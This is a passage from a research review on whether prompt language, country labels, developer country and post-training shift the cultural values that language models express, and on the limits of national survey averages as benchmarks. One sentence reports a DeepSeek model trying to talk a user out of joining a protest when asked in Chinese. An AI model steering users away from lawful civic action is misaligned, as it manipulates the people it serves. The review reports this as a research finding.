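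The difference in scores may explain this. A correlation ignores the overall level of the answers. Suppose a model rates everything one step lower in German than in English, and this happens to bring it closer to the German averages. Liu and colleagues' score would rise, while the correlation would stay the same. Their score could also rise if answering in German only made a model spread its percentages more evenly over the options, as real populations tend to do. Comparing the German answers with other countries' surveys would show whether the gain is specific to Germany.

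The results also depend on which models are tested. With GPT-5, the newest model that Liu and colleagues tested, the label helped far more than the language did. Prompting in Chinese raised its match with China from 0.835 to 0.860, while adding the label to an English prompt raised it to 0.895. Using both raised it only slightly further, to 0.898. Prompting in German did not improve GPT-5's match with Germans. For GPT-4, prompting in Chinese helped much more than the label did.

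Newer models may follow labels better, but a model's age can't fully explain why some models need the language less. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also tested the older GPT-4, and on the World Values Survey its answers tracked the differences between countries better with an English label (0.39) than with the local language alone (0.20).

In most current models, naming a country probably has a stronger effect than writing the prompt in the local language, though the language adds to the effect for some countries. This applies to steering a model toward survey averages, and the results are different when people ask for advice.

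### When users ask for advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas. In one, an eldest child must choose between a job abroad and staying to care for ageing parents. The country label was a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

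When both prompts named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, but this change was not statistically significant. The average language effect across the three models was only 0.03 points, so a study that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

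If the opposite shifts are real, the values of people who speak these languages don't easily explain them, because Claude and Gemini got the same translated dilemmas and their developers both train on large amounts of web text. The cause seems more likely to be how each company selects its data or trains its model.

But the shifts may not be real. The p-values for Claude and Gemini are 0.017 and 0.034. The usual correction for testing three models lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167, and neither result clearly passes. Each language also had only one translation, made by Google Translate. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that formal Hindi may sound more deferential than casual English, whatever advice it contains.

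The audit reports that country labels had larger effects than language, but its method for estimating them is weak. It ran the English prompt without a country label only for the United States, and its prompts to the rating models included the user's country. A rater could therefore score the same advice differently for an American and an Indian.

A fairer comparison is between the local-language prompts with and without the label, since the raters knew the country in both cases. Across the eight countries where the language was not English, adding the label made advice more collectivist by about 0.17 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.53 points more collectivist for Mexico to 0.17 points less collectivist for Brazil. For Nigeria, where every prompt was in English, the label lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.8. The label therefore still seems to have an effect, though a smaller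 one than in the headline figures.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found no such effect in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. In 55 requests for advice, naming any of 12 countries changed the tone of the answers but not the positions they took. One possible reason is that the prompts used the wording "I'm writing to you from" followed by the country, which gives the user's location but not their background, as "I am from India" would. A Swedish engineer on a work trip could also write to Claude from India. The rating model also did not see the prompt, so the country was less likely to influence its scores.

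These audits measure where advice falls on a scale, not how closely it matches the values people in a country report. A shift toward collectivism might move advice closer to what Indians report in surveys and further from what Japanese people report. The four-cell arithmetic is the same for both measures, but only a comparison with survey data can show whether a shift improves the match.

### The same design for factual questions

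Asking in the local language helps models answer factual questions about everyday life, even when the prompt already names the country. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models questions such as what age children start preschool in China or in the United States. They asked about each country in both English and the local language.

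Models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. Asking in Persian did not raise scores on questions about Iran (−0.95 points), which Ying and colleagues attribute to models trained on little or no Persian.

Every question names a country, so these gains correspond to LC − EC. For values, the same comparison showed almost no average gain in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data, possibly because details such as common children's snacks appear mostly in text in the local language, while plenty of English text describes what Chinese or Indonesian people are supposed to believe. Researchers therefore can't assume that using a language that improves a model's knowledge of a country will also bring the model's expressed values closer to those of the people there.

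### Does the developer's country matter?

A developer chooses the training text, the people who rate answers and the principles the model should follow. It also has to obey its government's laws. Any of these could explain a difference between a Chinese model and an American one.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* by Buyl and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the developer matters. Western models expressed more agreement with traditionally Western values than Chinese models did. The prompt's language also mattered, since asking in Chinese made models more favourable to political figures who support Chinese values.

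On general value surveys, the developer's country seems to matter much less. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models from American, European and Chinese companies, and all ten matched the same four countries best: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 matched Americans better than people in any other country. Even when prompted in Chinese, both DeepSeek models they tested matched Chinese respondents slightly less well than GPT-4 and GPT-5 did.

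Luther and Brown also report that two DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of language and label. Their choice of constants makes this result less convincing than the survey results, but it supports the same conclusion.

These findings are compatible if developers influence a model's answers on politics more than on other subjects. A Chinese company has strong reasons to control its model's answers about Chinese leaders, and fewer reasons to adjust those about leisure or divorce. DeepSeek's attempt to dissuade a user from joining a protest, which Piper observed only in Chinese, would fit this explanation.

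In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested each combination of developer's country and prompt language. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, tasks that psychologists have found East Asians and North Americans respond to differently, and used the two companies' image generators for two more tasks. In one task, the model chose which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. Americans more often pair the two animals, while East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky.

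Neither the developer's country nor the prompt's language reliably reproduced the differences found between people. Differences between American and Chinese models matched the human pattern on 7 of 18 measures, and differences between English and Chinese prompts matched it on 8. The models' picture descriptions focused more on the background in English than in Chinese, the reverse of what studies of people would suggest. These tasks concern thinking styles and emotions more than values, but the results are a good reason not to treat a model as a bilingual person whose outlook changes with the language.

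Hu and colleagues compared only one American and one Chinese text model, though, so they can't separate the effect of the developer's country from everything else that distinguishes GPT-4o from ERNIE. This is a serious problem because models vary a lot even within one company. Zhong and colleagues found that expressed values differed more between small and large versions of the same model than between Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. To estimate the effect of a developer's country, researchers need several developers in each country and models of similar size and age.

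### Post-training as a rival explanation

Post-training could make models from different countries more alike, and could also make two models react differently to the same language. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. One principle is to choose the response that most supports equality, which clearly bears on survey questions about women and work.

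Pourdavood compared Claude Sonnet 4's survey answers with those of people in 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those from Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85), while the United States ranked 14th (0.77). On most items, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average. Claude refused more often when the instructions framing the task as a survey were removed, but the values in its remaining answers did not change.

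Comparing Claude with country averages exaggerates how unusual its views are. A country's average blends people who disagree, whereas Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 items with several usable answers. A single Dutch person with firm opinions would also look more extreme than any country's average on many questions. So even if no country's average matches Claude's views, that is weaker evidence than it seems that they come from the constitution rather than from any population's writing.

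The people who write online may also hold stronger views than the populations they come from. Pourdavood did not test a version of Claude without the constitution, so the study can't show what the constitution contributed. Measuring that would require comparing two models with the same pretraining but different post-training.

Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's advice may be more individualist than Gemini's because of Claude's constitution and Gemini's more multilingual training. This is plausible, but the audit compared finished products without varying either factor, so it can't show which stage of training made them differ.

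### Stereotypes and unknown writers

A country label may affect a model's answers by calling up a stereotype. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini about an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. When told to answer as a Russian, Llama began several answers with "Comrade".

Stereotypes can also distort the scores. JEV's Saudi characters scored 43 points lower on indulgence than its American ones, although the published scores differ by only 16. On long-term orientation, they scored 33 points lower than the American characters, while the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one.

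In Jeripity Venkata's audit, all three models gave Japanese users advice that was more collectivist than the survey benchmark for Japan. The audit's explanation, that the models have an outdated image of the country, may be right, but the benchmark is rough. For advice about an arranged marriage, for example, the benchmark is national attitudes to divorce.

A stereotype can still improve an alignment score if it shifts the model's answers in the right direction. Country labels worked especially well for individualism and the importance of religion, where national reputations are strong and often roughly correct. So a good match when the prompt names a country is little evidence that the model learned from people there. It may have learned from what foreigners write about them in English, which would also help explain why country labels often work better in English.

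The language effect doesn't show whose writing produced it. Liu and colleagues tested Spanish against surveys from Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Without a country label in the prompt, a model's Spanish answers are the same for all three. If those answers match Chileans' survey answers better than the model's English ones do, the cause might be text by Chileans, but it might equally be text by Mexicans who happen to agree with them, by Spanish speakers in the United States, or by English authors translated into Spanish. All four cells of the design could contain the same numbers in each case.

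## Is a country's survey average a fair measure of a culture?

Nearly all of these studies score models against survey results for whole countries, usually the average answer to each question. A model that scores well on China has matched figures that combine the answers of farmers in Gansu and bankers in Shanghai. If people within China differ from each other more than China's figures differ from those of other countries, the figures may not describe a culture, and a model that doesn't match them may still match many Chinese people.

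### The case against countries

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that measured work values on four of Hofstede's dimensions. Only 16–21% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was within them. On some dimensions, more of the variation was between occupations than between countries. Occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, even with just seven categories, such as workers, top managers and students. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

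The 80% comes from the averages of whole study samples, so it doesn't describe individuals. Averaging hides disagreement within a sample, which raises the share of variance between countries, while mixing samples of students and managers from the same country lowers it. The share between countries can be far smaller for individual answers. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own estimate that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey responses.

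The claim that most other groupings work better than countries is weaker than it looks, because several of the groupings that did well, including economic freedom and corruption, are statistics about whole countries. Sorting people by how free their country's economy is still sorts them by country, but into fewer groups. Occupation and social class are stronger alternatives because they vary among people in the same country.

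National averages also leave out similarities between people of the same religion in different countries. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, analysed the answers of 243,118 World Values Survey respondents in 88 countries. People who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike than people who didn't, both within and across countries, even on questions that weren't overtly religious. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled one another. But country predicted people's answers better than religion did, so the results don't show that religion could replace national averages. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study, Norenzayan describes the differences between countries as "much larger".

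### The case for countries

Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, used a computer to group 299 regions in 28 countries by how similar their average World Values Survey answers were. Most regions grouped with others from their own country, which would be unlikely if nationality mattered little. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew borders with little regard for language or culture, 58 of 64 regions grouped this way.

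Van Pinxteren (2019) objects in *National Culture and Africa Revisited* that administrative regions are the wrong unit. If two regions of a country have the same mix of two ethnic groups, their averages will match however much the groups disagree. He repeated the analysis with 187 ethnic and language groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, using Afrobarometer survey data. He found that 67% of these groups clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91% of the African regions in the original study. All 12 Liberian groups fell into one cluster, while Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine.

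The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The Afrobarometer mostly asks about government, and questions such as how well the president is doing could make a country's groups look similar even if their values differ. But some groups had as few as 50 respondents, so their averages are noisy and could make groups look different by chance. Even so, nationality clearly matters in many of these countries, and a single average is clearly not enough for Uganda.

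*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest case for using countries to study culture, comparing national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people's values toward a centre. The paper reports that nations capture most of the variation in World Values Survey answers once the answers are averaged by town or region. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained almost no additional variation. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that religion matters within countries, although its effect could be consistent but small.

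Regions within a country can also differ systematically. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* used data from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and found that the regions varied in individualism much as countries do.

### How both sides can be right

Suppose people in two countries rate the importance of obedience from 1 to 10. The averages are 5 and 6, and the answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The averages are then half a standard deviation apart, so the two curves overlap by 80%, according to *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018). If you pick one person at random from each country, the person from the country with the lower average will give the higher rating about 36% of the time.

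With equal numbers of people from each country, the country accounts for very little of the variation:

- variance between countries = 0.5² = 0.25 (each average is 0.5 from the overall average of 5.5)
- variance within countries = 2² = 4
- share between countries = 0.25 / (0.25 + 4) ≈ 6%

Yet a survey would easily detect the difference between the countries' averages. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the uncertainty is 2/√1000, or about 0.06, for each average and about 0.09 for the gap between them. The gap of 1 is 11 times as large. In a real example from Hanel and colleagues, with almost the same overlap, Yemenis' average trust in science is about half a standard deviation higher than Americans'.

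Averaging also explains how country can account for most of the variation between towns. Suppose the variance in answers is 10 between countries, 2 between towns in the same country and 88 between people in the same town. Country then accounts for 10% of the variation between individuals. If researchers average the answers of 100 people in each town, the 88 shrinks to 0.88, and country accounts for 10 / (10 + 2 + 0.88), or 78%, of the variation between town averages, even though the individual answers are the same.

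Akaliyski and colleagues call averaging a country's survey answers the "miracle of aggregation" because it removes random noise. But it also removes real disagreement between people who live in the same town, such as the devout and the secular. That may be fine for comparing societies, which *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) treats as a separate tradition from the study of individual minds.

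A country's survey average is less suitable for deciding whose values a model expresses. In the obedience example, a model that answers 6 matches the second country's average exactly. But about 31% of people in the first country would answer 6 or higher, so the model's answer is not unusual there either.

How much countries appear to differ also depends on the survey questions. *Religion and global cultural diversity* reports that the importance people give to religion differs 5–10 times more across countries than the importance they give to family, politics or work. A test of a language model with many questions about religion will therefore show much larger differences between countries than one about family.

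### Ten models and 50,000 Europeans

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University compared models with individual people rather than national averages. They used European Social Survey interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, conducted in 2023 and 2024. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, asking each model every question 20 times and taking its most common answer. They then scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

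Richer and better-educated people generally matched the models better. The gap between people who felt best and worst off on their household income was 0.039. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.035 below average. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.09, wider than the gap within any single social characteristic. That comparison slightly exaggerates the role of country, because the highest and lowest scores among 30 groups will usually be further apart than those among five.

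Bulgarians might match a model less closely because more of them are poor or Orthodox, for example. To check, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have roughly the same social make-up as the whole sample. The differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

For most models, country alone explained 15–22% of the variation in people's scores, about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics combined. Together, country and those characteristics explained 28–43%, so each explains some variation that the other doesn't.

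For six of the ten models, country explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the wider set of questions. The 21 questions ask how much respondents resemble a person who, for example, likes adventure. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set, which covers subjects such as climate change and the European Union, may reflect a country's politics and media. How much country matters depends partly on whether opinions on such subjects count as values.

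These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 16–21% from management research, because they measure how well people match a model rather than how much people's values vary. Each person's score also averages dozens of answers, which removes noise just as averaging across a town's residents does.

A good match doesn't always mean shared values, either. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall scores, and both tended to pick the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so a model can score well with people who disagree completely.

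The researchers prompted only in English, so their results show which Europeans a model's English answers resemble, but not whom its Bulgarian answers would resemble. The 15 social characteristics also did not include language.

### Countries with several languages

In a country such as Belgium, the national average combines Dutch and French speakers, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose 60% of a country speaks one language and gives an average answer of 4, while 40% speaks another and gives an average of 6. The national average is 4.8. Measured against that average, a model that reproduces each community's answer exactly will be off by 0.8 in the first language and 1.2 in the second. A model that answers 4.8 in both languages will get a perfect score even though it matches neither community.

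Real language communities may be much closer together than that. Switzerland's language border lets researchers compare languages within one state, and separate scores have been published for its German, French and Italian regions, as well as for English- and French-speaking Canada. Taras and colleagues object that reports of regional scores often leave out how much people within each region differ, and so treat the region as uniform, just as other reports treat the country.

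India is a harder case. In its 2011 census, about 44% of people gave Hindi as their mother tongue. If researchers compare a model's Hindi and Tamil answers with the same Indian average, a model that correctly reflects a difference between the two communities can't match that average in both languages. Tamil also falls well short of the World Values Survey's 15% threshold for a translation. Unless the national team translates the survey into Tamil anyway, Tamil speakers who don't know any of the survey's languages can't take part.

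### People and questions missing from the data

The European Social Survey and the World Values Survey both leave emigrants out of their home country's sample, so when many people have left a country, its average describes those who stayed.

Surveys also lack answers to some questions in some countries. The Afrobarometer data had no Algerian answers about having neighbours of a different religion, so van Pinxteren used Morocco's figure instead, which he discloses. An alignment score for Algeria built this way would partly measure agreement with Morocco. Dropping such questions could also distort the score if they cover the sensitive subjects on which people disagree most.

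Models also create gaps by refusing to answer. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions from their main analysis because at least one model never answered them. Most of the eight were about controversial topics or particular institutions, and four were also among the questions people most often left unanswered.

Even complete survey data may not be comparable across countries. Wightman and colleagues cite research finding that value scales from the World Values Survey don't measure quite the same thing outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They also point out that models' training data probably includes the survey's questions and published results. A model that answers like the average Egyptian may therefore have learned those results without learning much from what Egyptians write.

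### A better target

A fairer test would compare models with groups of respondents who share a home language, region, religion or level of education. Much of the data already exists. The Afrobarometer records respondents' home language, and *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* divided more than 260,000 World Values Survey participants by region, ethnicity, religion, education, income and class.

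Groups within a country can differ in ways that a national average hides. In four West European countries, including Belgium, France and Sweden, *A Threat to the Occident?* found that Muslims and Christians cared more about tradition, conformity and security than non-religious people did. A model's answer that looks too traditional for the average Belgian may therefore match the values of many religious Belgians.

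Grouping survey respondents by home language would also let researchers compare a model's French answers with those of French speakers in Belgium, Switzerland and France separately. It could also identify some emigrants, such as Turkish speakers in the German sample, as long as they speak a language used in the interviews.

Another option is to group people by their survey answers rather than by labels such as religion or ethnicity. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) does this with World Values Survey data from 81 countries. The resulting groups may capture shared values better, but they are harder to connect to a prompt language or to the people who wrote a body of text.

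Dividing a population into finer groups requires a larger survey. If a survey of 1,200 people distinguishes two languages, three regions, three religions and three levels of education, it has 54 groups with an average of about 22 people in each. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average for a group that size is about 0.42, compared with 0.06 for the whole country.

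Researchers may not need to survey every combination, though. Wightman and colleagues predicted people's scores almost as well by adding the separate effects of country and each social characteristic as by allowing those effects to interact. If the same holds for values themselves, researchers could estimate each characteristic's effect from the whole sample and add the effects together. They would still have to check whether this method works for language.

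## When several countries share a language, whose values does the model express?

Surveys record where each respondent lives, but a question typed in Spanish doesn't specify which country the model should answer for. Spanish, like Arabic, English, German and Portuguese, is pluricentric, meaning it has several national standard forms. A model that learns values from Spanish text learns them from a mix of countries, weighted by how much text each country's people publish rather than by its population.

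A region's share of text can differ greatly from its share of the world's population. For *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, a study of regional grammar, Dunn (2021) collected 16.65 billion words from web pages under national domains such as .nz for New Zealand. Western Europe had 5.7% of the world's people but supplied 14.6% of the words, while South Asia had 23.3% of the people and supplied 2.7%. National domains only roughly indicate where text comes from. Few American sites use .us, so North America's share was just 1.4%, compared with 8.5% in tweets Dunn collected around cities.

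*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) lists 48.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Spanish web text from Spain, 12.8 billion from Argentina and 10.8 billion from Mexico. Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain but less than a quarter as much text. The counts come from CEREAL, a web corpus with country labels introduced in *Elote, Choclo and Mazorca* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2024). They probably overstate Spain's share a little, because the corpus now includes pages from Basque, Catalan and Galician domains, according to the project's website, CEREAL-es' *el Corpus del Español REAL*. Developers filter web text before training, so the proportions in any particular model may differ.

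### A worked example

Suppose a survey asks how important it is for adult children to live near their parents, from 1 to 10. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Country | Average answer | Share of text | Share of population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spain | 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Argentina | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| Mexico | 8 | 20% | 60% |

The two ways of weighting the countries give different averages:

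- weighted by text: 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.2
- weighted by population: 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

A model that reproduced its Spanish text perfectly would average 5.2, which is 1.6 points below the average person in the three countries. Its average would be 0.8 points from Argentina's, 1.2 from Spain's and 2.8 from Mexico's. The model's values would therefore appear closest to Argentina's on the standard test, although Argentina supplied only a fifth of the text.

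A researcher can't infer the sources from the answer, either. A blend of 40% Spanish and 60% Argentine text, with nothing from Mexico, also gives 5.2. She could estimate the shares by using many questions on which the three countries differ in different ways, but only if nothing else affected the answers, and post-training also affects them.

The result also depends on how she records the answers. Suppose everyone in each country gives that country's average answer, and the model copies these answers in proportion to each country's share of the text. It will then give the answer 4 in six out of ten tries. If she averages many tries, she gets 5.2, which is closest to Argentina's average. If she takes the most frequent answer, as some studies do, she gets 4, which is Spain's average.

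### Comparing Spanish answers with Spanish speakers

Liu and colleagues found that prompting in the local language works better when a single country uses the language. They suggest that a Spanish prompt may instead bring out the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries. That is plausible, but they compared the Spanish answers with surveys from only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Their list of the 66 countries and territories in the latest World Values Survey wave doesn't include Spain, Portugal or France. Researchers would need to add the European Values Study, a sister survey, to check whether a model's Spanish answers are closest to those of the country with the most Spanish text.

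Even a good match with Chileans does not have to come from Chilean text. When prompted in English, DeepSeek-R1 matched Chileans (0.895) almost as well as it matched Americans (0.897).

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares a model's answers with those of everyone interviewed in the same language, so it doesn't have to choose a country. This adds a third way of weighting countries, by survey sample size. If the samples in the example were equally large, the target would be 6, which reflects neither the countries' shares of the text nor their shares of the population.

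Changing the language without naming a country moved the four models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly brought them closer to the answers of people interviewed in that language. Gemini 2.5 Flash got closer by only 0.012, and the other three ended up slightly further away than they had been in English. When the prompt asked how a person from a named country would answer, all four got closer, by 0.019 to 0.075. These averages cover seven languages, including Hindi and Russian, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from countries sharing a language.

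### Brazil, Portugal and the English-speaking countries

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared two languages that many countries share, English and Portuguese, with two spoken mainly in one country each, Danish and Dutch. They asked models to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and to summarise each interview. They never named a country, so the language was the only clue to which country the citizens came from.

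The 35 topics came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Rystrøm and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). They gave each model 300 prompts per language, with varied wording, and kept between 111 and 299 usable replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled every imagined citizen as for or against the topic.

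Each topic's score is the share of imagined citizens in favour of it. The alignment score is the rank correlation between these shares and the shares in favour among real survey respondents. It is high if topics popular with the imagined citizens are also popular in the survey.

To compare alignment with Americans and alignment with local people, they used a regression, a method that estimates how several factors contribute to a result. In simplified form:

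alignment = baseline + local match + (US difference, if the comparison is with Americans)

The regression estimates the last two terms separately for each model and language. "Local" means the countries where people speak the language natively. A positive US difference means that the model's answers match Americans better than they match local people, which Rystrøm and colleagues call US-centric bias. They found it in all six models in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

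Americans writing most of the English text could explain the English result, but so could post-training by American companies. Rystrøm and colleagues compared the English answers with those of people in countries including Australia, Canada, Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's models matched the United States best, but Gemma matched Canada best. Gemma probably didn't learn mostly from Canadians. Most pairs of countries in the study have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model can easily match one country best because of text from another.

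A blend of countries explains the Dutch result less well, since few Americans write in Dutch. English text, translations and English post-training are more likely causes.

Rystrøm and colleagues scored the models' Portuguese answers against Brazil and Portugal separately, and against all Portuguese speakers together. Each larger Gemma model matched every population, including Americans, better than the last. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 Turbo did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o did only about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Improvements that apply to every population reveal little about whose values a model expresses. The researchers draw conclusions about the contrast with the United States, but not about whether the answers are closer to the values of Brazil or Portugal.

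### The noise in these scores

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked how stable each model's scores were when questions on the same topics were reworded. When they repeatedly resampled people's survey answers, the correlations between samples ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' correlations were lower, especially in languages other than English.

They used another regression to relate alignment to this self-consistency and to skill in each language, as measured by standard tests. The coefficient for consistency was 0.62, so a model whose consistency was 0.1 higher had an alignment score about 0.06 higher. Skill was less reliably related to alignment. Gemma models with greater skill in a language had better alignment in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models had worse alignment. The best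 alignment scores were only around 0.4.

Inconsistent answers lower a correlation even if the underlying values match. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.5 from one set of prompts to the next, while the survey shares are almost exact. The highest expected alignment is then √0.5, or about 0.71. A true correlation of 0.6 with Americans and 0.5 with the Dutch would show up as 0.42 and 0.35. The gap shrinks too, so noise could hide a US-centric bias in the languages where models are least consistent. Finding no clear bias in Portuguese is therefore weaker evidence than finding one in English.

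### Which country's words do models prefer?

More evidence exists on which country's words and grammar a model favours. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (2025), Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues gave nine models 30 multiple-choice questions about Spanish, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. They told each model to answer as a native speaker of one of seven varieties. All nine did best on the Spanish of Spain. GPT-4o, the strongest, got 29 answers right for Spain but 21 for Mexico and Central America, the region with the most speakers.

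Kawasaki found much the same on a larger scale, with ten models and words from 21 countries. When asked which of several words people in a country use, nine of the ten models scored highest for Spain. All ten scored lowest for Chile, although only three countries have more text in CEREAL. Chilean vocabulary differs a lot from Spain's, which may be why having more text than most countries doesn't help.

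Equatorial Guinea has the least text, yet it ranked third on the same test. Its vocabulary is close to Spain's, so a model could do well by giving Spain's answer. A model could likewise appear to express a small country's values by giving the answers of a larger country with similar values.

Most models favour Brazilian Portuguese, the variety of the more populous country, over European Portuguese. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, wrote 74 everyday conversations that gave no hint of either variety. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). Llama 3.3 70B (15) and Qwen3 8B (10) wrote mostly Brazilian Portuguese. Some newer models were more balanced, including Gemma 4 31B (49) and Gemini 3 Flash (64). Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but its ratings agreed well with those of two language experts.

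Ferreira and colleagues think models default to Brazilian values in Portuguese probably because more of the Portuguese training text comes from Brazil than from Portugal. That would also explain why models default to Spain's values in Spanish, since Spain publishes more than any Latin American country.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining corpora. American forms made up 73–87% of the spelling pairs and 61–75% of the vocabulary pairs. In 21 post-training datasets, 76% of the forms were American. The share rose to 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety, which probably affects a model's values most directly. But an American spelling doesn't prove that the author was American or that the text expresses an American opinion.

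Arabic differs because models default to a variety that no country uses as its everyday speech. They often reply in Modern Standard Arabic even when the prompt is in a dialect. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested whether the standard variety also dominates models' internal representations, the numbers they compute while processing text. Using travel phrases in 25 dialects and the standard variety, they measured how strongly each variety attracted the representations of the others. If no variety dominated, each would score about 1/26, or 0.038, and the scores stayed close to that. The samples were modest and the models fairly small, but the variety in which a model replies seems to be a poor guide to its internal representations.

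The direction of a preference can also depend on the task. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) gave models identical prompts in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. When models supplied the word for a definition, they favoured terms associated with simplified characters. When they chose the best-qualified person from a list of equally able employees, they tended to favour names associated with traditional characters. The study attributes the choice of names partly to particular characters and to how models split text into pieces, so a preference for Taiwanese names does not necessarily reflect a favourable view of Taiwan.

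### Words are not values

A model that writes Brazilian Portuguese doesn't necessarily express Brazilian values. An American self-help book translated in São Paulo, for example, uses Brazilian words but may still express American values. Changing the spelling doesn't necessarily change the values either, because a model can follow an instruction to use European spelling and still give the same advice.

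In this section, only Rystrøm and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compare models with people's values. The other studies test vocabulary, grammar, spelling, the choice of names or internal representations. The two kinds of result can't simply be combined. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues found no US-centric bias in Portuguese, and Ferreira and colleagues found a strong preference for Brazilian wording, but they tested different models. A better study would measure wording and values in the same replies and check whether models that write more like Brazilians also answer more like them. Training models on English news from different continents tests the link between text and values more directly.

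### Spelling, script and dialect as cues

National varieties are also useful to researchers, who can change the country that a prompt suggests while keeping the language almost the same. In an idealised model, each country's weight in the answer depends on its share of the text and on how often its text contains the cue:

weight of a country ∝ share of text × frequency of the cue in that country's text

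Argentines use *vos* for "you", where Spaniards and most Mexicans use *tú*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *vos* appears in 50% of Argentine texts and 1% of texts from Spain and Mexico. Multiplying these rates by the text shares from the earlier example gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Argentina, 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for Spain and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for Mexico. Argentina's weight rises from 20% to 0.1/0.108, or 93%, and the expected answer moves from 5.2 to about 5.9, close to the Argentine average of 6. If a real model's answer didn't move, the model might not be using the cue, or its answer might come from post-training instead of the blend of countries.

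Text does contain such cues, and they go beyond a few well-known words. Dunn trained a program to identify the country of a text from its grammar alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for 17 national varieties of Spanish and 0.96 for 14 of English. It distinguished Brazilian from European Portuguese almost perfectly. Using individual words worked even better, but partly because texts mention local places, such as Christchurch in New Zealand. However, Dunn's samples were 1,000 words long, while a survey question is one or two sentences. A researcher who wants grammar to suggest a country may need to put a longer message before the question.

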